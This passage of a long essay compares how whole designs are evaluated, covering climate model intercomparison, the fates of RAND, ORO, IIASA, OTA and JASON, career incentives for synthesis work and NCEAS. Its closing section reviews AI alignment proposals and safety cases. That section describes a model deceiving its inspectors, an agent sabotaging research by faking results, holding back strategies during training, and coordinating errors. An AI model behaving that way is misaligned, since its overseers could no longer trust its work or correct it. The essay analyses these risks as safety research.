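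The other proposal is to open the database while teams are still submitting scenarios, so that they can see and fill the gaps. But teams could also see one another's results and adjust their own, on purpose or not, which would make agreement weaker evidence than when they worked without seeing the whole collection. The new community database already gives researchers some of this access. Its organisers might be able to help teams fill gaps and still get independent results if each team had to register its assumptions and submit a first set of results before seeing anyone else's.

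### Inputs that nobody can check

A more basic objection is that some of the inputs are arbitrary. Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in 2013 that integrated assessment models were "close to useless" for analysing policy. He was thinking mainly of cost-benefit models. He complained that modellers could choose almost any discount rate, which reduces the value of future costs and benefits. He also thought their damage functions, the equations that convert warming into economic loss, had no basis in theory or data.

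Both inputs can greatly change the answer. Damage of $1,000 a century from now is worth $226 today at a discount rate of 1.5%, but only $20 at 4%. For the damage function, suppose that 2°C of warming costs 1% of world income. Then 6°C costs 9% if damage grows with the square of the temperature increase, and 81% if it grows with the fourth power. Researchers cannot tell which curve is right from experience of small amounts of warming.

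Pindyck later preferred to ask experts directly about the chance of very bad outcomes. Nordhaus had already run a similar survey after critics said that DICE, his cost-benefit model, underestimated damage to things without a market price. Schneider and Lane (2005), in *Integrated Assessment Modeling of Global Climate Change*, report that the natural scientists in his survey expected extreme warming to do 20 to 30 times as much economic damage as the conventional economists did. Asking experts therefore still involves an arbitrary choice, because someone has to decide which experts to ask.

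The survey was still useful. Most respondents in both groups thought that a nasty surprise was more likely than a pleasant one. When researchers ran DICE with this whole range of opinion instead of a single best guess, the recommended carbon tax was several times higher. Allowing for the uncertainty therefore strengthened the case for action, even though the model could not determine how bad the damage would be.

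Most of the models in the IPCC's reports on cutting emissions do not use a damage function. Their users choose a climate target and look for the cheapest way to meet it. This is a fair answer to half of Pindyck's objection, although someone else must still decide whether the target is worth its cost. The discount rate remains a problem. Suppose removing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air will cost $300 in 55 years. At a 5% discount rate, this is equivalent to about $20 today, so the cheapest plan will use that removal instead of any present cut that costs more than $20.

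Critics think this helps explain why so many scenarios relied on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide later in the century, mostly by growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon. Nobody had done this at anything near the scale required. Because the technology appeared so often, it could seem unavoidable, and governments could use it as an excuse for delay. The climate scientist Kevin Anderson called the models "the wrong tool for the job".

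Modellers reply that many of these limitations are not permanent. A team can limit carbon removal, lower the discount rate or assume that people change how they live, and then compare the results. The sixth report also tested how far each scenario depended on changes faster than any in the past. It found social and institutional obstacles more serious than technical or physical ones, which suggests that the community is not interested only in technology. Modellers have also published more of their code and documentation. As with RAND's studies, critics can make some of their objections only because the assumptions are visible.

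Intercomparison can't catch every bad input, though, as a recent case shows. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes climate scenarios that banks use to test their finances. It takes its energy and emissions pathways from three integrated assessment models. In 2024 it adopted a new damage function from a study in *Nature* by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute. The study estimated that climate change would reduce world income by 19% within 26 years.

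Other researchers then found that unreliable economic data from Uzbekistan had a large effect on the results. Excluding that country reduced the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. The original team retracted the study in December 2025. Their revised mid-century estimate was 17%, close to the original but with a wider uncertainty range.

Comparing the network's three models could not have exposed the mistake, because the network applied the same damage function to all of them. The critics found it by re-examining the data.

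## What happened when a sponsor withdrew?

RAND, Aerospace and IIASA are easy to study because they still exist, but many similar bodies lost their sponsors. Between the Second World War and 1991, the US Defense Department supported more than 70 of the centres now called FFRDCs. Only ten remained in 1995, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995). The department usually withdrew the others' special status, and most of them carried on without it.

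### The Army's quarrel with Ellis Johnson

The US Army set up its Operations Research Office (ORO) in 1948 under a contract with Johns Hopkins University. The Army paid for the work and used it. ORO had 220 staff in 1952 and, according to INFORMS's *Operations Research Office/RAC*, 197 in 1960. During the Korean War, more than 100 of its staff, subcontractors and consultants worked in Japan and Korea. They tried to inspect every destroyed enemy tank to find out what had knocked it out, and they persuaded the Air Force to use B-29s for tactical bombing at night.

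The Army and its analysts never agreed on what the office was for. Many of the researchers expected to study every aspect of war, while the Army mainly wanted help with logistics and supply. Ellis Johnson, the director, also talked freely to the press. ORO ran a summer programme for high school students, and the Washington Post reported some of the students' classified work under the headline "A-Attack to Kill 80%, 11 Boy Scientists Predict".

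The Dupuy Institute's *Historians and the Early Era of U.S. Army Operations Research* (2019) quotes the historian Charles Shrader on the reasons for the break. He lists officers' distrust of analysts, doubts about whether the studies were timely and well focused, and ORO's widening interests, but he gives the most weight to Johnson's "irascible personality". Johns Hopkins refused to dismiss Johnson, so the Army and the university agreed in 1961 to end the contract.

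The Army still wanted the analysts. That September, a new non-profit, the Research Analysis Corporation (RAC), took over ORO's offices, research programme and staff, whose salaries stayed the same. Some people resigned, and a senior analyst joked that RAC stood for "Relax and Cooperate", but the work continued.

The Navy also changed who managed its analysts, but the new terms gave the analysts more freedom. In 1967 it complained that studies from its Center for Naval Analyses, then run by the Franklin Institute, were late and unrealistic. The University of Rochester agreed to take over only if the centre could spend 23% of its budget on research of its own choosing.

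RAC had no such protection. The Army would not let it work on fundamental, long-range problems, which made it harder for RAC to compete for large projects. The Army then said it would no longer support RAC as a federal research centre, and in 1972 RAC sold itself to a private company. In January 1973 the Army opened its own analysis agency, whose staff worked directly for the organisation they were assessing.

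ORO's methods fared worse than its staff. After 1961 the Army's analysts relied less on evidence from the field and more on models and war games. By the early 1970s, RAND researchers were pointing out that combat data did not support the relationships in the Army's simulations. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data itself and so has an interest in the matter, attributes the change to several causes, including the Vietnam War and new management methods at the Pentagon, so ORO's closure was at most part of the reason. The institute reports in *The ORO/RAC/GRC Library* (2021) that ORO's library has since disappeared.

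### The United States stops paying for IIASA

IIASA had more than a dozen member countries, but the United States and the Soviet Union paid the largest dues, about $2 million a year each in the early 1980s. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) describes how the Reagan administration withdrew from the institute.

In 1981 the administration proposed halving the budget of the National Science Foundation's international division, and the division chose to drop IIASA. It gave three reasons: other priorities, poor research, and the Soviet Union's failure to give as much as it received. Congress restored the money for 1982. The administration then removed it again for 1983 and added national security as a fourth reason. Congress rejected the first three reasons but left the President to judge the fourth.

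President Reagan explained the decision to the Austrian chancellor in a letter of 20 March 1982, now in the Reagan Library's *International Institute for Applied System Analysis* file. He mentioned limited funds and better uses for them, then Soviet access to Western scientists, techniques and data. He also cited Soviet-sponsored oppression in Poland and a recent espionage case. A British magazine had accused a Soviet official at IIASA of spying on North Sea oil exploration. The official denied the accusation but resigned.

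Meadows (1987), an environmental scientist who had worked with researchers at IIASA, found the security argument laughable because the institute did no secret work, left its offices unlocked and used antiquated computers. The National Academy of Sciences, the American member, read the classified evidence and still wanted to stay. But people who have seen the evidence disagree about it, and McDonald does not try to settle it. Still, the letter suggests that Reagan's main complaint was about the Soviet Union, not anything IIASA had published.

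Because IIASA's members were scientific bodies, American membership could continue without the US government. The National Academy withdrew at the end of 1982, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private society in Massachusetts, replaced it. The American Academy raised $1.15 million for 1983, which was 57% of the American dues.

The withdrawal weakened support from other members. Britain's Royal Society left, and no other British body could find the money to replace it. French support began a long decline. The Soviet Union nearly left because its officials found it hard to justify paying when the American government did not. By 1987 the American member was paying about half of what it owed, most Eastern European members had cut their foreign-currency payments to match, and IIASA's council had reduced the official dues accordingly.

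The American Academy spent years trying to regain public funding. Congress set aside $500,000 for IIASA projects in the 1986 budget, but the White House rejected the proposal in March 1987. Later proposals did better, although each took 14 or 15 months to get through scientific and security reviews.

The US government restored full support only after it found a new use for the institute. At a climate conference in November 1989, American officials resisted targets for cutting emissions, saying nobody knew enough about how to make the cuts or what they would cost. President Bush told his science adviser to fill this gap in knowledge, and IIASA was an obvious place to do some of the research. The American Academy had also threatened to give up its membership, and security fears had faded as the Cold War ended. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute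 of Applied Systems Analysis* page, the government resumed full funding in 1992.

### Congress closes its own evaluator

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because most of its technical advice came from government agencies that wanted money for their own programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes formal safeguards that seem strong. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the office. The office could begin an assessment only at the request of a committee chair or the board, or on the director's initiative after consulting the board. Its reports compared policies without recommending one.

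In 1995 OTA had a budget of $22 million and 190 employees, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995). It also relied heavily on outside contractors and advisory panels. George Rathjens, whose Safeguard figures the operations research society had criticised, chaired the panel for OTA's history of defence research centres. Amoretta Hoeber, who had argued against him in that dispute, was a member of the panel.

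OTA produced about 750 assessments and other papers in 23 years. Critics said it was slow, duplicated other agencies' work and favoured Democrats. A full report could take 18 months or more, by which time Congress might already have voted.

The most serious accusation of bias followed a 1984 OTA study by the physicist Ashton Carter, which was sceptical of President Reagan's plan for a defence against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's general procedures but accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan. Experts from the missile defence programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory disputed the study's technical accuracy. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the study, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage replied that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence, and, as with Safeguard, neither side trusted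 the other's choice of judges.

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994 and wanted to cut $200 million from Congress's own $2.4 billion budget. OTA accounted for less than 1% of that budget, but closing it would provide 11% of the cut. Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, said that OTA had "good, solid professionals" but that other agencies could do the same work.

Some Republicans opposed closing OTA. Amo Houghton proposed moving its work to the Congressional Research Service with 50 fewer jobs and about a third less money, and the House agreed. The Senate's appropriations committee objected that the merger would harm the research service. The Senate then voted 54 to 45 to set aside another attempt to save OTA, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). Under the final bill, OTA closed at the end of September, three months after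 publishing its history of other research centres.

The bipartisan board could protect OTA's reports from one party's control, but it had no power over the budget. During the Congress that closed the office, the House did not even appoint its members to the board.

Later events count against the claim that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. Congress used the National Academies more for a short time, then returned to its earlier level. The Government Accountability Office began technology assessments in 2002 and completed 16 by 2019, fewer than one a year. OTA's total of 750 includes many short papers, so the totals are not directly comparable, but the other agencies clearly did not take over all of its work. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA and could reopen the office by funding it. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to do so, but the final budget did not include the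 money.

### Who else would pay for JASON?

JASON is a group of academic scientists, about 50 of them in 2019 according to Gizmodo, who have advised the Pentagon and other parts of the US government since around 1960. MITRE ran the group under a Pentagon contract, through which other agencies also ordered studies. In March 2019 the Pentagon let the contract expire, saying that its requirements had changed. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOD Advisory Panel Disbanded* cites press reports that described the decision as a way to save money.

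None of these explanations included a claim that JASON's work was poor or unwelcome. Defense News (2019) noted that the group had criticised Pentagon ideas in the past. Its advice may therefore have made it enemies, but that does not show why the contract ended when it did.

Several agencies had already asked for studies that summer, but JASON still needed a sponsor to pay for the staff and organisation behind them. Its vice chair, quoted by International Business Times, warned of "a very real chance" that the group would disband within weeks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, stepped in at the last minute. In June it gave MITRE $5 million for eight months of support and three studies, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019). Members of Congress from both parties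 had meanwhile written to the Pentagon asking for a permanent solution. JASON survived and was still writing reports for the National Science Foundation in 2023.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration withdrew support from several evaluators at once. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's office for operational test and evaluation to shrink from 94 people to 46. Congress had created the office in 1983 to check whether new weapons worked in realistic conditions, independently of their developers. In his memorandum, Hegseth called some of the office's functions redundant, much as Packard had complained of duplication at OTA.

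In December 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, announced that the National Science Foundation would break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. The centre is federally funded and maintains a climate model that researchers use around the world. Vought accused it of "climate alarmism".

The administration also left the IPCC in stages. In February 2025 it kept American officials away from an IPCC meeting in China, and NASA ended its contract for the staff who supported the working group on cutting emissions. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. By then, American universities had formed an alliance, with help from the American Geophysical Union, to nominate authors for the next report. Like the American Academy in 1983, the alliance could keep American scientists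 involved but could not replace the government's money or its vote on the reports' summaries.

### Did having several sponsors help?

RAND displeased its main sponsor, the Air Force, and survived. It refused to support the B-70 bomber, and the Air Force initially halved RAND's 1961 budget to $7 million, but the Defense Department restored the money before the budget went to Congress. By then RAND had begun working for the Secretary of Defense and other clients. From 1963 to 1973, its staff on Air Force work fell from perhaps 900 to 400, while the number working for other clients rose from about 200 to 600.

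| Body | Who paid | Had its work displeased the sponsor? | Who else needed it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORO, 1961 | The Army | Partly, but its director had done so more | Mainly the Army itself | A new body took over the staff |
| IIASA, 1982 | Members in many countries | Soviet conduct was the main complaint | The other members | Survived with less money |
| OTA, 1995 | Congress | Yes, especially on missile defence | Committees, which did not control its budget | Closed |
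| JASON, 2019 | The Pentagon, with other agencies buying studies | No public evidence | Several agencies | Survived on a short contract |
| RAND, 1961 | Mostly the Air Force | Yes, over the B-70 | The Secretary of Defense and others | Survived and diversified |

Having several sponsors also caused problems. The Air Force felt that RAND's work for the Secretary of Defense had compromised its own confidential relationship with RAND, and IIASA's members used one another's missed payments as a reason to pay less. JASON had many customers but nearly closed because it depended on a single contract to fund its organisation.

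Outside demand seems to have mattered more to a group's survival than whether it had displeased its sponsor, provided that someone had both the money and the authority to act on that demand. RAND survived despite having annoyed the Air Force, and JASON nearly closed without any known offence.

Four withdrawals are too few to show that the number of sponsors affected whether an organisation survived. ORO and OTA each had one sponsor and ceased to exist as organisations, while IIASA and JASON had several and survived. If two of the four were going to end regardless of their funding, the chance that they would be the two with a single sponsor is one in six. If JASON is also counted as having one sponsor, because one contract held it together, the chance that both organisations that ended would have a single sponsor rises to one in two. These cases are also well known, and historians and reporters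 may have noticed them because they were unusual.

The 70 or so defence research centres would make a better test. A researcher could record how much of each centre's income came from its largest sponsor, then compare what happened to the centres that lost that sponsor. Many lost support between 1965 and 1972, when the Vietnam War and pressure from Congress affected them all, so they would provide fewer than 70 independent cases.

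## Do researchers who combine other people's work get grants and credit?

An evaluation group that keeps its sponsor still needs people who can make a career of the work. Operations research tried to support such careers with prizes and practical journals. Evidence from the rest of science is mostly about interdisciplinary research. It is only a rough guide to whole-design evaluation, because interdisciplinary researchers often collect new data or invent new methods, while evaluators mainly combine existing results.

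### Do broad proposals win fewer grants?

The best-known evidence comes from the Australian Research Council, which funds basic research in every discipline through a single national competition. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) covers all 18,476 proposals from 2010 to 2014, including the rejected ones. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 research fields and state what percentage of the project belonged to each. Bromham and colleagues used these percentages to score each proposal's interdisciplinarity from 0 to 1, with a formula biologists developed to measure species diversity. A project split equally between biology and art scores higher than one split between biochemistry and genetics.

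Proposals with higher scores were less likely to succeed. The fitted equation was

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × score)),

which gives 20.5% for a proposal in a single field and 14.7% for one with the highest possible score. At those rates, the broader researcher would have to submit about 39% more proposals to win the same number of grants.

The pattern remained after Bromham and colleagues controlled for the main research field, the number of investigators and the type of university. It also appeared in nearly every field, so it is not simply a result of strong fields joining with weak ones. But Bromham and colleagues had no independent measure of a proposal's quality, so reviewers may have undervalued work they only partly understood, or the broad proposals may have been less focused on average.

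Oxley (2025), in *Partial and particularistic*, provides some evidence that reviewers are one reason interdisciplinary proposals struggle to get grants. She observed grant panels at many kinds of funder and interviewed their members. Individual members tended to assess only part of an interdisciplinary proposal and to favour the approach of their own field.

If disciplinary panels cause the difficulty, it should shrink when funders do without them. *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals* (Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo, 2022) analysed 5,330 evaluations of 1,928 proposals from 2015 to 2017 at COST, a European programme that does not organise its reviews around such panels. Interdisciplinarity had a negligible and statistically non-significant effect on a proposal's score, whatever the reviewer's field.

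This result is encouraging, but COST differs from the Australian competition in more than its review system. In *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone* (Information Matters, 2022), Seeber and colleagues left open whether the advantage would extend to national schemes or to grants for individuals and small teams. A funder could test this by sending the same proposals to both disciplinary panels and individually chosen reviewers and comparing the scores.

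A British study seems to contradict the Australian one. Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021), in *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding*, examined 44,419 grants from the UK's seven research councils between 2006 and 2018. They compared researchers funded by at least two councils with researchers funded by only one, using 709 pairs, one from each group, with similar universities, grants and publications in 2006–2010. From 2011 to 2018, the researchers funded by at least two councils won more and larger grants.

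Both studies can be right. Sun and colleagues had no data on rejected proposals, so the interdisciplinary researchers may have been more successful because they applied more often, although Sun and colleagues thought it more likely that these researchers had become better at attracting money. The study also included only people who had already won grants, so it left out those who tried to work across fields and never got started. And a chemist with one grant for pure chemistry and another for a medical project would count as interdisciplinary, even if neither project combined the two fields.

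That last possibility may describe a workable strategy, in which a researcher wins grants for projects that specialists recognise and does the broader work alongside them. Park, Maity and colleagues (2026) found in *Interdisciplinary Papers Supported by Disciplinary Grants Garner Deep and Broad Scientific Impact* that papers produced this way do well. The strategy is less useful to someone who wants to evaluate complete designs full time, because that person has no specialised project to offer.

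### Fewer papers and shorter careers

Grants depend partly on a record of publication, and interdisciplinary work seems to slow publication down. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, studied 854 scientists at American university research centres that work with industry, along with about 32,000 of their articles. They judged how interdisciplinary each article was from the works it cited:

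score = 1 − the sum, over every pair of fields, of (similarity of the two fields × share of references in the first × share in the second).

The sum includes each field paired with itself, which counts as a similarity of 1. Suppose half of an article's references are in one field and half in another. The score is 0.05 if the fields are closely related, with a similarity of 0.9, and 0.45 if they are distant, with a similarity of 0.1.

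Leahey and colleagues compared a scientist at the 80th percentile of interdisciplinarity with one at the 20th. The more interdisciplinary scientist published 24 articles, compared with 26 for the other, and received 297 citations, compared with 253. Once Leahey and colleagues accounted for the effect of writing fewer papers, which these citation figures leave out, the overall effect of interdisciplinarity on citations was slightly negative. Interdisciplinary scientists also had more hits and more flops.

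These scientists published less in the years when their own work was more interdisciplinary, so the difference is not just due to less productive people choosing such work. Looking for the cause, Leahey and colleagues found that journals did not take longer to review the broader articles, and that broader unpublished drafts were, if anything, more likely to eventually be published. The drop in publications was smaller for teams that had worked together before. Leahey and colleagues concluded that scientists are delayed mainly while learning about other fields and working with people from them, though they acknowledged that these tests show associations, not causes.

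Scientists who published in several fields, but kept each paper within one field, were more productive than others. This may help explain why researchers funded by several British councils did so well. However, Sun and colleagues found that these researchers' papers received fewer citations than those of their matched peers, the opposite of the direct effect in the American study. They counted citations for only five years, though, and interdisciplinary papers may take longer to gain recognition.

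Recent work at the University of Michigan suggests that the kind of breadth matters too. *Does interdisciplinarity pay off?* (Hindi, 2025) reports that Sidney Xiang, Daniel Romero and Misha Teplitskiy distinguished a paper's topic from the knowledge it draws on. Drawing on knowledge from several fields was associated with getting published, but having an interdisciplinary topic was not. An evaluator might therefore do better by using several fields to answer a question that one journal already covers than by choosing a question that no single journal covers.

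Publishing two fewer papers over a career is a small loss, but the Leahey study covered people who already had positions at research centres. Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024), in *Slow convergence*, followed 154,021 people who received doctorates in biomedical fields between 1970 and 2013. They scored each person's early papers by the share of references outside the paper's main discipline, and treated five years without a publication as the end of a research career. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% had stopped publishing within about eight years, while it took more than 20 years for half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers to stop.

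The comparison concerns an extreme group, and some of its members may have left for good jobs in industry. A student who publishes only one paper is also more likely to get an extreme score, and might have left research anyway. Still, Berkes and colleagues found that people who began with broad interests tended to narrow them, while people who began as specialists broadened later. Young researchers who notice this pattern have a reason to specialise first.

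### Why are reviews cited but seldom rewarded?

Review articles, which summarise and organise other people's findings, are the most familiar form of synthesis. They can attract a lot of attention, partly at the expense of the papers they review. *Creative Destruction* (McMahan and McFarland, 2021) used 5.9 million articles published between 1990 and 2016 to examine what happened after an article appeared in one of the Annual Reviews journals, which publish authoritative surveys of research. It estimated the effect from a sample of about 144,000 articles, allowing for the usual rise and fall in citations as an article ages.

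The model predicted that its baseline article would receive about 11% fewer citations in every year after a review first cited it. For the articles that Annual Reviews actually cited, which differed from the baseline in length, journal and other ways, the median predicted loss was nearly 40% for each review. At that rate, an article that would have received 20 citations a year would get about 12 after one review. Other researchers typically cited the review instead. About 30% of reviewed articles gained citations, often because they connected separate groups of researchers and the review had made them landmarks.

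McMahan and McFarland measured how often each article was cited alongside reviewed ones, to try to separate the effect of reviews from the kind of article that authors choose to review. This doesn't settle whether reviews cause citations to fall, because an author may write a review just as researchers are moving on to new questions, in which case citations to the older papers would have fallen anyway.

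Despite these citations, a review may do little to help its author get a job. There is little direct evidence about how hiring committees treat reviews, but suppose two candidates have 300 citations each, one from five experiments and the other from a single review. A committee that needs someone to run a laboratory would probably learn more from the experiments, since the review may be popular because it saves readers time. Annual Reviews also invites experts to write its articles, which do not go through standard peer review, so an invitation is mostly a sign of the author's existing reputation.

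University departments, which have a large say in hiring and promotion, are mostly organised by discipline. According to *Interdisciplinarity dilemma*, a study of academic careers, universities use rankings of specialised journals to decide whom to hire and how to distribute money. A researcher who publishes for several fields may have few papers in the journals that any one department counts. Someone who writes long evaluations for a sponsor may have even fewer.

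### A centre that collects no data

The National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis (NCEAS) opened in Santa Barbara, California, in 1995, giving ecologists a budget and a place for synthesis. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded it. Two ecological associations and an NSF official had called for the center because ecologists were collecting data faster than anyone was combining it. At the time, many ecologists worked alone and guarded their results, according to NCEAS's *Our History*.

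Baron, Specht and colleagues (2017), who had run such centres themselves, describe the method in *Synthesis Centers as Critical Research Infrastructure*. Researchers propose a question they could answer with existing data. The centre judges the proposal's scientific promise and the mix of people, and may suggest changes to the team. A working group of up to 20 people then meets for several days at a time over several years, often sharing papers and data online before the first meeting. The centre pays for travel, and its staff make the arrangements and help combine data from different sources. Postdoctoral researchers and visiting professors live nearby and keep projects moving between meetings.

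In the 1990s, one group studied how to design marine reserves, where fishing is banned. It gathered evidence that such reserves increased the number, size and variety of fish, and that the benefits spread to the surrounding water. Baron and colleagues write that this work contributed to a network of protected areas around California's Channel Islands and to a 1999 state law. Another group estimated the value of the services nature provides to people, and its 1997 paper had nearly 16,000 citations twenty years later.

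Governments invested up to $34 million per synthesis centre. Halpern, the director of NCEAS, counted more than 3,500 scientific papers, nearly 200 postdoctoral fellows and over 11,000 visiting researchers in slides for the centre's thirtieth anniversary. These figures don't give a fair cost per paper, because NCEAS has had other sponsors and the participants' employers paid most of their salaries.

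The meetings seem to have helped. *Collaboration and Productivity in Scientific Synthesis* (Hampton and Parker, 2011) drew on ten years of research into NCEAS groups and found that they published more when they met in person and when they included a resident scientist. Teams spread over many institutions usually publish less, but at NCEAS they published more. Participants also became more visible and collaborated more afterwards. According to Baron and colleagues, participants' number of co-authors grew more than six times as fast as that of a random sample of authors in ecological journals.

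Those comparisons do not show how much of the change NCEAS caused. The centre chose its groups partly for their promise, and ecologists who apply to join a working group probably already like collaborating. Groups that were going well may also have chosen to meet more often. A fairer test would compare the later careers of applicants the centre narrowly accepted with those of applicants it narrowly rejected.

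### When the first grant ended

NSF supports such centres for a limited time. An earlier agreement between NCEAS and NSF provided for less funding in its last two years, with cuts to the fellowships and working groups that distinguished the centre. Baron and colleagues date the end of NSF's main support to 2010, but according to NCEAS's own history it lasted 17 years, which would mean it ended in about 2012.

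California and the university had also contributed, and in its report for 2011–12 NCEAS (2012) recorded matching funds from both. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation later gave a grant that helped the centre take on a wider mission, according to UC Santa Barbara's *New Moore Foundation Funding Supports UCSB Ecology Synthesis Center*. NCEAS formed a partnership with two conservation charities and took on more applied projects, including one on salmon in Alaska. Other centres tried different solutions, which Baron and colleagues describe:

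| Centre | Original source of money | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| NCEAS, California | NSF and the state | Continued with many sponsors and more applied work |
| National Evolutionary Synthesis Center, North Carolina | NSF | Replaced in 2014–15 by a smaller, university-funded centre for evolutionary medicine |
| National Institute for Mathematical and Biological Synthesis, Tennessee | NSF | Began selling evaluation services before its grant ended |
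| Australian Centre for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis | The Australian government | Closed in 2014 after four years |
| Canadian Institute of Ecology and Evolution | Fees from member institutions | Continued on a small budget, without long-term computing staff or fellows |
| Powell Center, Colorado | US Geological Survey | Still had its original sponsor in 2017 |

The Australian centre lost its funding because its funders prioritised primary research. Baron and colleagues argue that governments should treat synthesis centres like telescopes or research ships, which many scientists share and no single project could afford. They had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the table gives it some support. Most centres that replaced public money with other sources became smaller or narrower, and foundations and clients tend to pay for answers to their own questions.

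By 2025, many of the centres modelled on NCEAS had closed, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *One of Santa Barbara's Best Kept Scientific Secrets Turns 30* (2025). In an anniversary appeal, NCEAS called itself one of the last places that funds such work and asked the public to pay for more working groups. A supporter had promised $50,000 in matching funds.

### Standing without pay

The IPCC gets researchers to do synthesis without paying them. Governments and other organisations nominate experts, the panel selects authors from among them, and the authors' employers continue to pay their salaries. Authors spend years assessing other people's research, but they can then tell a university or a funder that an international body chose them. Governments also approve the summary of each report line by line, so authors know that their intended readers will look at it.

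It is hard to tell how much standing researchers gain from writing IPCC reports. Most of the leading climate policy modellers helped write them, but many were probably selected because they were already prominent. Their journal articles from the model comparisons would have helped their careers even if the IPCC had not selected them.

Unpaid authorship suits professors with secure jobs better than researchers on short contracts, whose next employer may want to see papers reporting their own original research. NCEAS could pay a young scientist's salary for one to three years, and the scientist could leave with publications. An IPCC author needs an employer willing to give up some of the author's time.

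## How are alignment proposals judged as whole designs today?

The first comparisons of whole alignment proposals came from individual researchers. In 2020 Evan Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. Most earlier papers had analysed one plan at a time, but Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asked the same four questions about each plan:

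- Outer alignment: if the model really tried to achieve its training objective, would we like the result?
- Inner alignment: will training produce a model that tries to achieve that objective and not some other goal?
- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford to train the system this way without losing the lead?
- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do the jobs people want advanced AI to do?

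Hubinger included the last two because a plan can be safe but useless. Doing nothing, for example, is safe in this sense but doesn't stop anyone else from building something dangerous.

One of the plans was to train an AI in a simulated world that rewards honesty and cooperation, then have people inspect it with tools that reveal its internal workings. Hubinger thought inspectors might well catch a model that had learned a rough substitute for the intended goal, but probably not one actively trying to deceive them. Another plan was imitative amplification, in which a person answers questions with a model's help, the model learns to imitate the assisted person, and the cycle repeats. In theory the result would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting one another. The plan might fail on performance if some problems need a flash of insight that no such tree could reproduce.

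Because Hubinger asked the same questions about every plan, a plan's weaknesses were harder to overlook. But nobody had built the systems, so he could rely only on arguments, and he gave no probabilities or costs. He also warned that the plans' inventors might not endorse his versions. Readers could learn which questions each plan left open, but they couldn't tell which plan to choose.

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, applied a single test to a range of plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expected that an AI's abilities would suddenly extend to new kinds of problems, but that the good behaviour its developers had trained into it would not. He argued that most plans did not address this difficulty. If he was right, many of them would fail whatever their other merits. Readers who doubted his premise learned much less from the exercise. As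 in the Safeguard debate, the choice of question did much to determine the answer.

Since 2023, Gavin Leech and various colleagues have periodically published "shallow reviews" of AI safety research, which cover far more work than Hubinger or Soares did. The reviews list research agendas, along with the people pursuing each one, its aims, its recent papers and some criticisms. They are a good way to find out what exists, but readers can't tell from a list of agendas whether any combination of them would make a safe system.

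### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is narrower than these reviews, because it concerns one system in one setting. The developer starts with a main claim, such as "this system will not cause a catastrophe when our staff use it for research", and divides it into sub-claims until each is supported by evidence. The evidence may be a test result, a proof or a survey of experts. Because the argument is divided this way, a critic can point to the exact step that fails. A good case also lists "defeaters", which are facts that would undermine the argument if true, and explains how the developer has addressed them.

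*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might use to show that an AI system is safe into four groups. A developer might argue that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe (inability), that other measures would stop it from causing one (control), that it is capable but reliably chooses not to (trustworthiness), or that a credible AI adviser judges it safe (deference). Inability arguments stop working as models improve, so developers will eventually need one of the others.

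### A safety case based on debate

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published the first detailed sketch of a trustworthiness case in 2025. The paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025), describes a hypothetical AI company with a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research in an offline data centre. Developers send the agent a question. It works for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They worry that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking results, and that its work will be too hard for people to check.

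The proposed remedy is to train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge decides who is right, and training rewards them accordingly. In the version Buhl and colleagues had in mind, one debater breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The judge is a model trained to imitate human judgement.

Debate saves work because the debaters follow only one line of argument. If every claim has ten possible replies and a debate lasts six rounds, a complete examination would have a million endings to judge instead of one. The hope is that skilled debaters foresee where the other lines lead, so the single result matches what the complete examination would have found. Buhl and colleagues compare this to a game of Go, which covers a tiny fraction of the possible moves but still gives evidence of who plays better.

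Their case has four key claims:

| Key claim | Proposed evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can | Further training brings little improvement | The agent might avoid trying some winning strategies so that training never reinforces them |
| An agent that debates this well is nearly always correct | A proof that debate matches the complete examination, and trials of human judges | Some false arguments may be too hard to refute, and judges may share biases |
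| The agent will stay as accurate in use | Developers keep retraining it through debate | Retraining must be frequent and correctly set up |
| A few errors cannot cause a disaster | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | The agent might coordinate its errors across several papers |

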